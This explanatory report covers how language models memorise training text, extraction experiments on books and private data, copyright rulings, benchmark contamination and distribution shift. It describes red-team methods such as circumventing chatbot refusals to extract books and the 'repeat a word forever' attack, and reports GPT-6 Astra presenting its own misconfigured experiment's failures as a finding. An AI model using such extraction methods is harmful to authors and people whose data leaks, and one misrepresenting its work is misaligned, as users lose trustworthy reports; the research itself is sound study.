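Morris and colleagues object that a model can produce a correct output without having stored it. Cooper and colleagues accept that output alone does not prove storage, since a chatbot will repeat any sentence in its prompt, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. But if a model gives training text a far higher probability than comparable new text, prediction from general patterns cannot explain the difference, so this kind of comparison largely answers the objection. Cooper and colleagues also argue that the supposedly unseen passages in the earlier experiments may have had near-copies in the training data.

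The standard test misses a good deal of memorised text. A model fails if it gets a single token wrong, such as writing "Mom" where the book has "Mum". The test uses only one prompt, and it works poorly on chatbots, which tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that earlier researchers had recorded as memorised by Pythia, probably because of small numerical differences between computer systems.

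Probabilistic extraction measures how likely the model is to produce the 50 tokens when the software samples. A researcher runs the whole passage through the model once and multiplies the probabilities of each of those tokens. The book researchers counted a passage as extracted if the result was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model gives 49 of the tokens a probability of 99% but the remaining one only 40%, with another token more likely in that position. The passage fails the standard test, yet sampling would produce it about a quarter of the time. If every token instead had a probability of 60%, the passage would pass the standard test, but sampling would produce it only about once in 120 billion attempts.

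Probabilistic extraction needs access to the model's probabilities, which users of commercial chatbots often lack. In its usual form it also ignores near-exact copies, and it can miss text that the model has memorised but would hardly ever output. Cooper and colleagues looked for such text in Llama 3.1 70B by comparing *The Da Vinci Code* with a book by the same author that came out after the model's training data ended. They counted a passage from the older book as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any new passage in the later book. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% could be obtained word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage that only just counted as memorised would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

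### Whole books in open-weight models

A model with a low average extraction rate may still have stored a few works in full. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tests 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. The researchers started a new 100-token test about every ten characters in each book. They calculated how much of each book fell within at least one 50-token stretch that the model would reproduce with a given probability.

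| Book and model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| The same book, Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| The same book, Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of about 0.6% on randomly chosen sequences from Books3, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Most of the 200 books studied were memorised to a similar extent as *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. The proportion of heavily memorised books cannot be generalised to Books3 as a whole, because the researchers chose half of the 200 deliberately and included many popular titles.

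A model's size only roughly predicted how much of a particular book it had memorised. At the 50% level, the much smaller Pythia 12B reproduced slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did. Among Llama models of similar size, the newer ones usually memorised more. Meta had trained all of them on Books3, so choices made during training evidently matter too.

These tests supply real text from the book at every step, so a high score alone does not show that the model can write out the book. To test this with *Harry Potter*, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B just the first few words and let it continue from its own output, adding only chapter headings where it stopped. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The differences were mostly in formatting and spelling. Lemley and Cooper report that the same program, starting from the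 first sentence, also produced hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost word for word.

As a check, the researchers tested books published after the Llama models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold.

### Books from commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that the downloadable Llama models lack. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four of these chatbots would still reproduce books. It measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that appear in the output in the right order and in closely matching passages of at least 100 words. This strict measure can miss text that the model reproduces out of order.

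| Model | Recall of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Longest matching passage | Researchers circumvented refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the book when the researchers simply asked them to, although Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted some early runs. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Its low score therefore shows that the safeguard worked in that run, but the rest of the book may still be in its weights.

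*Harry Potter* was an extreme case. The researchers tested eleven books still in copyright, and recall was 10% or less in most of these experiments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded 94% on four books: *Harry Potter*, *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and two in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The sample favoured high scores, because Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised most of the books. None of the four models could continue a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended.

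The table does not rank the models by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mainly reported the run that produced the most text. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025, and the results show that post-training and filters did not reliably prevent recitation in that generation of chatbots. Developers have since released newer models, for which there appear to be no comparable published results, so the findings do not give a current rate of recitation.

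### Diffusion models

The models discussed so far write one token after another. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, often more than one at a time and in any order. Most image generators also use diffusion, but they start from random visual noise and gradually remove it. In 2023, a group led by Nicholas Carlini showed that these image generators can memorise too, by extracting recognisable training images from them. Researchers count an image as memorised if it closely resembles a training image, because requiring every pixel to match would be too strict.

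Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, compared the two designs on text. They trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.1 billion weights, on the same data, and then on a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. For each of 3,000 email addresses, they gave each model the 100 tokens that came before it. They counted an address as extractable if the model had at least a 50% chance of producing it within 10,000 attempts. The ordinary model had 213 extractable addresses and the diffusion model had 16. For phone numbers, the counts were five and none.

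Diffusion models reproduced much more training text when they filled in the blanks over more steps. Suppose a model has to fill in a first name and a surname, and two people, Anna Berg and Paul Stone, are equally likely. If it fills both blanks at once, it chooses each name separately and writes "Anna Berg" a quarter of the time. If it fills in the first name before the surname, "Anna" makes "Berg" nearly certain, and the chance rises to about half. LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model, reproduced nine addresses when it filled all the blanks at once and 179 when it filled them one at a time.

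Luo and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model may reproduce more text in this test partly because it was trained to complete text from its beginning. The results therefore show less leakage from the diffusion model in only one kind of use, and it may still store text that other prompts would bring out.

### Removing or blocking memorised text

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the data before training. This weakens the main cause, but the model may still memorise the remaining copy of each text. Deduplication also leaves quotations inside other documents. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still reproduce lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama that one of the test books quoted. Near-copies are also easy to miss. Morris and colleagues found that 1–2% of sequences in a web collection that had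 already been deduplicated became duplicates when cut to 64 tokens.

An output filter checks a reply before the user receives it and blocks text that matches a protected work. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who can run the model without it can still obtain the text. A filter that checks only for exact matches will let through a copy with a few changed words.

Training a chatbot to refuse such requests has a similar limit. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that this kind of post-training hides memorised text without removing it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes their estimates of how much text remains, objecting that the headline figures count matches of only five words, which a model could easily produce by chance. But Cooper accepts that the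 longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction, so the argument that memorised text remains after post-training holds even if the headline figures are far too high.

Unlearning is an attempt to change a model's weights so that it loses a particular text but keeps its other abilities. Eichin and colleagues stopped Pythia models from reproducing memorised passages by altering a small set of influential weights, mostly in the lower layers. They knew which passages to target and had saved copies of the model throughout training, whereas a developer who receives a complaint about a finished model may first have to find the memorised text. Removing too much could also harm the model's knowledge of rare facts.

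Unlearning is also hard to verify, because a failed extraction is weak evidence that the text is gone. The comparison with new text that Cooper and colleagues propose guards against false claims of memorisation, but it cannot prove that a model has stored nothing. The Hubble models allow a better check, because Wei and colleagues trained matching versions with and without the inserted texts. Researchers can apply unlearning to a model trained on a biography 256 times and compare the result with a model never trained on it. Commercial developers seldom have a matching model for comparison, and only retraining without the text guarantees that none of it remains.

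## When reproduced training text does harm

Whether reciting stored text does harm depends on what the text is, who receives it and what they do with it.

| Text the model reproduces | Useful or harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A section of a statute | A lawyer needs the exact wording | Parliament has amended the section since training ended |
| A fragment of licensed code | A programmer keeps the author's notice, as the licence requires | A company sells the code without the notice |
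| A song lyric | A user checks one half-remembered line | A chatbot gives anyone the whole lyric without paying the songwriter |
| A private address | A courier's assistant gives it to the driver | A public chatbot gives it to a stranger |
| The answer to a published test question | A student checks her homework | A developer presents the score as evidence of ability |

### Reproduction in ordinary use

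Extraction tests show what a determined person can get out of a model. AI developers have replied that such methods break their terms of use and that models otherwise rarely reproduce training text. Aerni, Rando and colleagues checked this in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave chatbots 3,696 everyday writing tasks, such as a travel blog post or a software tutorial, and searched 10 terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters (about eight words) with the chatbots' responses.

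Such matches made up 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model. Rates were similar in real conversations from two public collections. Explanatory writing contained at least three times as much matching text as creative writing, and encyclopedia-style articles averaged more than 27%.

Many eight-word matches are stock phrases, so the researchers also examined what people wrote for comparable tasks. The median human text contained no match. In film reviews, though, people produced the most extreme copying, because some reviewers had plagiarised. Chatbots also matched the web almost twice as much in news articles about events from before their training ended as in articles about later events, a gap that common phrasing alone would not explain.

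Long matches were rare, with about 2.5% of the outputs containing one of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000. At the lower rate, a service that sends 100 million replies a day would still send about 10,000 with a copied passage of 1,000 characters. Asking for creativity reduced copying on average but did not prevent occasional very long copies. The models date from 2024, but the web collection ended in March 2022, so the search would have missed newer training text, as well as any private text.

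Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, avoided that gap by using three models whose entire training data is public. They prompted the models with ordinary sentences and with the openings of training documents, which are the usual prompts for extracting training text. When they counted only outputs of at least 50 tokens that matched a training document in full, ordinary sentences produced at most 3 such outputs in 10,000, and document openings produced 14 to 52.

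In three of the four combinations of model and data, models given no prompt or one common word reproduced about as much training text as they did under extraction, or more. Most of this text was licences, code and templates that appear many times in the data, so a high reproduction rate does not necessarily mean much harm. The test sentences were not real user requests, and Barmina and colleagues caution that a model with a low average could still output a particular document.

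Some requests fall between ordinary use and extraction. For example, a person who asks a chatbot for a song's lyrics wants the exact text but isn't attacking the model. Such requests led to the best-known court ruling on memorisation.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

Copyright disputes over AI concern copying at three points. Developers copy works to assemble training data, the model's weights may themselves count as a copy of a work, and the model may output a work to a user. If the weights count as a copy, the developer may infringe copyright even if no user ever asks for the work. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model would also be making a copy, and a court could order the model's destruction.

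American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. It does not require the stored form to resemble the work, since a film on a hard disk is also just a string of numbers. The difficulty is that a model may produce the work on one attempt and something else on the next. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to decide by how easily the work comes out. (Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in some of the lawsuits the article discusses.)

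They think Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, because a few opening words and a fixed procedure yield nearly the whole text every time. It probably does not contain *Sandman Slim*, which they could not extract from it. If a work emerges only after thousands of attempts, they think the model likely contains no copy in the legal sense. If the weights held the one output in 1,000 that matches the book, they would also have to hold the other 999. By that reasoning, Microsoft Word would contain every book someone could type in it.

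Lemley and Cooper also give the main objection to this argument. The matching output might have a probability of 1 in 1,000 while each of the others has a probability of 1 in 100 million. The match is then 100,000 times more likely than any single alternative, and software that searches for the most probable sequence instead of sampling may find it on every run. Producing a match with a probability of 0.1% can therefore take about a thousand attempts or only one, depending on the software. For this reason, they set no numerical threshold and ask whether someone can extract the work with relatively little effort.

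This test would exclude much of what a model has memorised, including most of the passages from *The Da Vinci Code* that Cooper and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B. It would also make a model's legality depend on the state of research, since a better extraction method could make a lawful model infringing without any change to its weights. Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based only on what a model outputs, but they doubt that current law allows it.

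### What courts have decided

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA, granting an injunction, damages and a right to information, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the authors.

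In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court treated both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its replies as reproductions. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the legal exception for text and data mining covered assembling the training data but not training the model. OpenAI's appeal is pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

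The same Munich court went further in a case against Suno, a company whose model generates music. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reported on 31 July that Suno must pay damages. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still counts as a copy (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). They also found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by bypassing download restrictions.

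In England, the High Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, reasoning that the model's weights do not directly store the pixels of the training images. Lemley and Cooper note that the court considered a different kind of model and different evidence, so the conflict with the Munich ruling may stem partly from different facts. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

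US courts have not yet decided whether weights can contain a copy. They have mostly considered whether training is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the work. In 2025, federal judges in California ruled for the developers on this point in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The authors who sued did not show in either case that the model would output substantial parts of their books. The *Kadrey* judge also stressed that they had offered little evidence of harm to their market, so a claim with better evidence might succeed.

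Mills (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* that *Bartz* settled for $1.5 billion after a finding that Anthropic had stored more than 7 million pirated books. The payment therefore reflects how the company obtained the books more than what its models can reproduce. Lemley and Cooper still cited *Kadrey* as valid in mid-2026, but warned that only district courts had ruled on fair use in AI training.

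That changed in September 2026, when a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that the start-up had copied material from Thomson Reuters' legal database Westlaw to train a competing research tool, and that the court rejected its fair use defence. But the judges emphasised that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

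The lawsuit by authors and newspapers against OpenAI is a closer test, because judges have let claims about the models' outputs proceed. *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle with newspapers* (Cooke, 2026) reports that the parties were still contesting fair use in November 2026, when the music industry filed a brief in the case.

Where developers got their training copies may matter in such cases, as it did in *Bartz*. Liu and colleagues searched two collections of web text, totalling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the book passages they had extracted from commercial models. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words were in neither collection, but 80 of the 81 books were in known pirate libraries. This is circumstantial evidence that the developers trained on whole books rather than on excerpts quoted online.

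Developers benefit from controlling outputs whatever the courts decide about model weights. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Output filters address that liability, but they would not make the weights themselves lawful if the Munich ruling stands.

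### Private data and fine-tuning

Researchers have extracted private individuals' contact details from language models, usually with prompts that no ordinary user would write. In one attack, they asked the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It eventually began to output training text instead.

The risk is greater when a company or hospital fine-tunes a model, which means training a finished model further on its own records. A patient's note of 200 tokens would make up one part in 75 billion of a pretraining collection of 15 trillion tokens, but one part in 100,000 of a hospital's collection of 20 million tokens, and the hospital may train on its collection several times. The records also come last in training, so little later training overwrites them. Both conditions favoured memorisation in the experiments by Wei and colleagues.

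In the Enron experiment described earlier, 7% of the email addresses tested were extractable from the ordinary language model after it was fine-tuned on the company's emails. Luo and colleagues allowed so many attempts that an address could count as extractable even if each attempt had only about a 1 in 14,400 chance of producing it. Their prompts also included the text that came before each address. An outsider would seldom have that text, but an employee replying to an old email might paste it in without intending to extract anything. It is unclear how much of the leakage came from fine-tuning, because the Enron emails have been public for years and some may have been in the earlier training data.

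Health records raise the same problem. In 2023, Nils Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on court cases, health-care text and emails. They tested a defence called differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one sentence can affect the weights. The defence reduced leakage, but the models still leaked about 3% of the personal details.

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from pretraining. Liu and colleagues found that training on one author's books led models to recite books by unrelated authors, and Lemley and Cooper cite similar results for GPT-4. A company could therefore weaken a model's safeguards by training it on harmless documents, although Liu and colleagues tested books, not personal records.

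The harm depends on who can use the fine-tuned model. When the model reproduces a note from its training data, it reveals nothing new if every user is already allowed to read every record. But if the hospital uses the same model in a chatbot for patients, it may give one patient another's diagnosis. Unlike a database, the model's weights have no mechanism for limiting each user to the records they are entitled to see.

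### Answers to published tests

Benchmark questions and their answers often end up on the web, and from there in training data. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model can work out 60% of the questions in a 1,000-question test, and has also memorised the answers to 200 questions chosen at random. It gets those 200 right and 60% of the other 800, for a score of 68%. If a hospital chose the model for that score, the model would answer only 60% of the hospital's own new questions correctly.

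Testers with access to the training data can search it for the test questions, although a search for exact text misses translations and paraphrases. A match also does not prove that the model memorised the answer, since models do not retain most of their training text. Testers without access can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the second half word for word. If it does not, it may still have memorised the question, since any extraction test can miss memorised text.

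A more direct method is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new set, GSM1k. Models that gave the original problems a higher probability tended to lose more, which suggests memorisation. The leading models of the time did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones, so they could evidently solve such problems even if they had seen some of the originals.

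Models can score lower on a new version of a benchmark for reasons other than contamination. The revised AA-Omniscience dropped easy questions as well as public ones, so the fall in most models' scores does not show how much of their earlier scores came from memorised answers.

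## What happens when use differs from training

Even a model that has memorised no test answers can do worse in use than on a test, because users may send requests unlike any in the test or training data. The formal definition of distribution shift separates cases that need different remedies.

Let x stand for an input, such as a question, and y for the right answer to it. Training pairs come from a distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and answer. Live pairs come from another distribution, Q(x, y). Each splits into two factors:

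P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often an input occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each answer given that input. If P and Q are the same, there is no shift, and a large enough sample of training data is a fair guide to performance in use. If they differ, P(x), P(y | x) or both have changed.

| What changes | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | Q(x) differs from P(x) | A quiz app's model moves to a family-history service |
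| The right answer to the same input | Q(y \| x) differs from P(y \| x) | A country elects a new head of government |
| The kind of input | Q(x) is above zero where P(x) is zero | Users ask about a programming language invented after training |

Tamang and colleagues use only two categories: covariate shift, where the inputs change, and semantic shift, where the answers change. They count a fox shown to a classifier that can only reply "dog" or "cat" as semantic shift, since neither reply is right. A language model can write any word and might still name the fox correctly, so it makes sense to treat new kinds of input as a separate category.

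Training does little to prepare a model for any of these changes, because it rewards whatever works on the training data. A classifier that sees dogs almost only on grass may learn to detect grass instead, because that scores nearly as well. Data collection can hide such problems. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a handwriting dataset whose makers throw out illegible characters, although some characters are more likely than others to be written unclearly.

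### The same model with a different mix of requests

A model's error rate can be much higher in a new setting even if it handles every kind of request as well as before, because the mix of requests can change. Suppose it gets 2% of common requests wrong and 30% of rare ones. If r is the share of requests that are rare, the overall error rate is (1 − r) × 2% + r × 30%.

| Rare requests | Errors on common requests, per 1,000 requests | Errors on rare requests, per 1,000 requests | Overall error rate |
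|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of use | 19 | 15 | 3.4% |
| 40% of use | 12 | 120 | 13.2% |

The overall error rate almost quadruples, although the model is unchanged. The best way to improve the model also changes. In the second setting, halving the errors on common requests would lower the overall rate only to 12.6%, while cutting the errors on rare requests from 30% to 20% would lower it to 9.2%.

A change in the mix of requests can also reverse the ranking of two models. A competing model that gets 4% of common requests and 15% of rare ones wrong would be the worse of the two in the first setting, with an error rate of about 4.6%, but the better in the second, with 8.4%.

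This calculation can be done before moving a model to a new setting if the error rate for each kind of request and the new mix of requests are known. It assumes that the 2% and 30% error rates stay the same, which is less safe for the rare requests because they can differ widely. Questions about village schoolteachers and questions in a seldom-written language may both count as rare, but a model may be much worse at one than the other.

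If we know only the old overall error rate, we can still calculate an upper limit on the new one by multiplying the old rate by the largest factor by which any kind of request has grown as a share of the total. Here, rare requests grew eightfold, from 5% to 40%, so the limit is 8 × 3.4%, or 27.2%. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) applies this reasoning to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The limit is useless for inputs that never occurred in training, because their share has grown by an infinite factor. It also fails if the right answers have changed.

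### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied how well a classifier trained in one setting can do in another where few or no inputs come with right answers. Their best-known result, in the form that *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives, is:

error in use ≤ error in the training setting + ½d + λ

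The term d measures the distance between the training inputs and the live inputs. Any two classifiers that the training method could have produced disagree at some rate on each set of inputs, and d is twice the largest gap between those two rates across all such pairs. The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest sum of error rates in the two settings that a single classifier could achieve.

Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 5% of messages from the company that trained it. The rate at which any two candidate filters disagree differs by at most 20 percentage points between that company's messages and a new customer's. The single filter with the lowest combined error would misclassify 1% of the company's messages and 2% of the customer's. The trained filter's error rate on the customer's messages is then at most 5 + 20 + (1 + 2) = 28%.

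The proof compares our filter with the best joint filter. When our filter is wrong about one of the new customer's messages, either the best joint filter is also wrong or the two disagree. They disagree on the new messages at most ½d more often than on the old ones. Whenever they disagree on an old message, one of them must be wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates. Our filter's error rate on the new messages is therefore at most the sum of the best joint filter's error rate on those messages, both filters' error rates on the old messages, and ½d.

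The result explains why more training of the same kind sometimes cannot help. For example, the statement that a certain woman is head of government may have been true in the training data but has since become false. A classifier that sees only the statement must be wrong in one setting or the other, so λ is at least 100% on such statements. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David's conclusion that, when λ is large, nobody can hope to find a good classifier for the new setting by training only on the old one.

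The bound has serious practical limits. It covers only choices between two classes, as *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out, so a company could apply it to a spam filter but not to a chatbot's paragraphs. The distance d is hard to estimate because it involves a search over every pair of possible classifiers. A customer of a commercial model cannot estimate it at all, because the developer keeps the training data secret, leaving no training inputs to compare with the live ones. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the new setting, and someone who had enough of those could measure the model's error directly.

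Large neural networks are flexible enough that some network could probably do well in both settings, which makes λ small. But the same flexibility allows two networks to give the same outputs on all the old inputs and different outputs on the new ones, which makes d large. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) shows that when λ is zero, a closely related version of the bound reduces to the trivial statement that the new error is no greater than the old error plus the difference between them.

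### Why shift is harder to define for generative models

A large language model is trained on so much text that it is difficult to say what lies outside it, whereas a spam filter's developer can usually list what was in the filter's training data. To get inputs that a model had certainly never seen, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a model trained from scratch on short stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then added typos to the model's input. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo could not also change how the software divided a word into tokens. Changing the percentage of words with a typo gave precise control over the shift, which no outsider has with a commercial chatbot.

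According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, broad pretraining makes many settings less unfamiliar to a model, since it may have met similar language, code or images. But it can also make the model look more robust than it is, because a test that resembles the pretraining data shows little about how the model handles new goals, a new way of interacting or a hidden assumption. Examples in the prompt can similarly clarify a task or leave it ambiguous. If a user wants dates rewritten, the example "03/04" becomes "3 April" shows the model that the day comes first. The example "05/05" becomes "5 May" fits either order, so the model may go on to apply the wrong rule.

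Time causes a shift that affects every model. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or no text. The answers to some questions steadily go out of date after this date. If ministers stay in office for two years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time, about 39% of the ministers' names a model learned will be wrong one year after the cutoff, and 63% after two years. Developers also need time to train and test a model, so some of its answers are already out of date at release. Questions about ministers look the same as before, so nothing in the input indicates the problem unless the software supplies today's date.

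Pretraining and post-training use different data, so an input can resemble the data from one stage but not the other. For example, a model may be pretrained on millions of pages in Icelandic but post-trained on almost no sample conversations in it. It could then write Icelandic well but not reliably decline the questions it should. Format alone can also matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku named a sport for Michael Batkin only when the prompt lacked chat formatting.

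Shift can also come from changes in training. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models do better on demanding tasks while producing fewer tokens. A business that switches to the newer model can get different errors on the same requests. Its old error rates, and any warning threshold it set from the earlier model's confidence, may no longer apply.

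### Models trained on other people's prompts

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) presents LENS, the largest test of this kind on real prompts. LENS is built from WildChat, a collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. Seegmiller and Preum kept about 479,000 conversations classified as English and used only the first message and first reply in each.

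The study divided the prompts by time, user group and geography. The time split used 12 equal blocks in date order, called months. The user split grouped users, identified by IP address, by how early they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. The geographic split used nine cities and regions, including Tokyo, Paris and California. This gave 192 combinations of training and test data.

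They then fine-tuned three open models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, which produced 81 models. They compared each one with a model built from the same base model but fine-tuned on data from the test setting. For example, they compared a model trained on prompts from Tokyo with one trained on prompts from California by having both answer 100 new prompts from California. GPT-4o judged which reply was better.

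| Difference between training and test prompts | Combinations | Lost to the matching model | Won | Tied | Similarity of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| User group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Region | 72 | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

The last column gives MAUVE, a similarity score that would be 1 for identical distributions. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96. The published percentages for each row add up to only 97–98%.

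The paper's abstract summarises these results as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average share of comparisons that the models lost, not the amount by which their accuracy fell. A model could lose every comparison while giving acceptable answers, if the matching model's answers were always slightly better.

Time had a modest effect. Excluding ties, the matching model won about 54% of the comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if both models were equally good. Losses tended to grow as the gap between training and test lengthened. But this was also the mildest comparison, because a model trained on months 0 to 5 shares some source months with one trained on months 0 to 2.

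Better training replies for one group are unlikely to explain why the results for user groups and regions are so one-sided. The study tested every pair in both directions, and a model with better training replies would also have won on the other group's prompts, producing far more wins for models trained on the wrong group. The matching models may instead have seen near-copies of the test prompts during training. Heavy users often reused a template, and although Seegmiller and Preum kept only unique prompts, unique prompts can differ by a single word. Both published examples from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sport, so a "region" may partly reflect the interests of a few enthusiasts. A control comparing models trained on different samples from the same group would have helped, but the study has none.

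Language probably contributed too. A representative prompt from Paris is in French despite the English filter, and Seegmiller and Preum mention dialects, English as a second language and language mixing as possible causes. We therefore can't use the regional figures to separate the effect of where people live from the effect of how they write.

The findings apply most directly to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' messages and then wins customers of another kind. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones available, can draw on far larger and more varied collections than the 5,000 to 10,000 prompts behind each LENS model, so a new group of users is less likely to be wholly absent from the training data. A frontier model might also give better answers than either model in a LENS comparison, but LENS does not measure this. The 14-billion-parameter model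 did no better than the smaller ones, but that is weak evidence about models many times larger.

Other researchers have measured falls in accuracy, which are easier to interpret. Seegmiller and Preum cite a 2025 study by Yulong Wu and colleagues, who tested models' reading comprehension on passages that had changed since the versions in the pretraining data. Accuracy fell by up to 70%. The models were given the relevant passage, so missing facts cannot fully explain the result. Familiar wording may have helped them on the older versions.

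### Why benchmark scores differ from results at work

For the strongest models, the best recent evidence comes from tests on real work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores each model by the share of requirements its work met, using the same standards as for an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

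In October 2026, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own work, including the two at the top of the index, none met the standard for employees.

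The 65% average in the October test also doesn't show how serious some failures were. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues write that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. However, they had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

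Distribution shift only partly explains the gap between performance on benchmarks and performance at work. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models towards the tests. In the Epoch tasks, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. If benchmarks contain mostly clearly defined tasks and a job requires a lot of judgement, the overall error rate will be higher on the job, as in the reweighting example. *From Approximation to Emergence* also treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution, so replacing an automatic grader with a demanding colleague counts as a shift even if the task stays the same.

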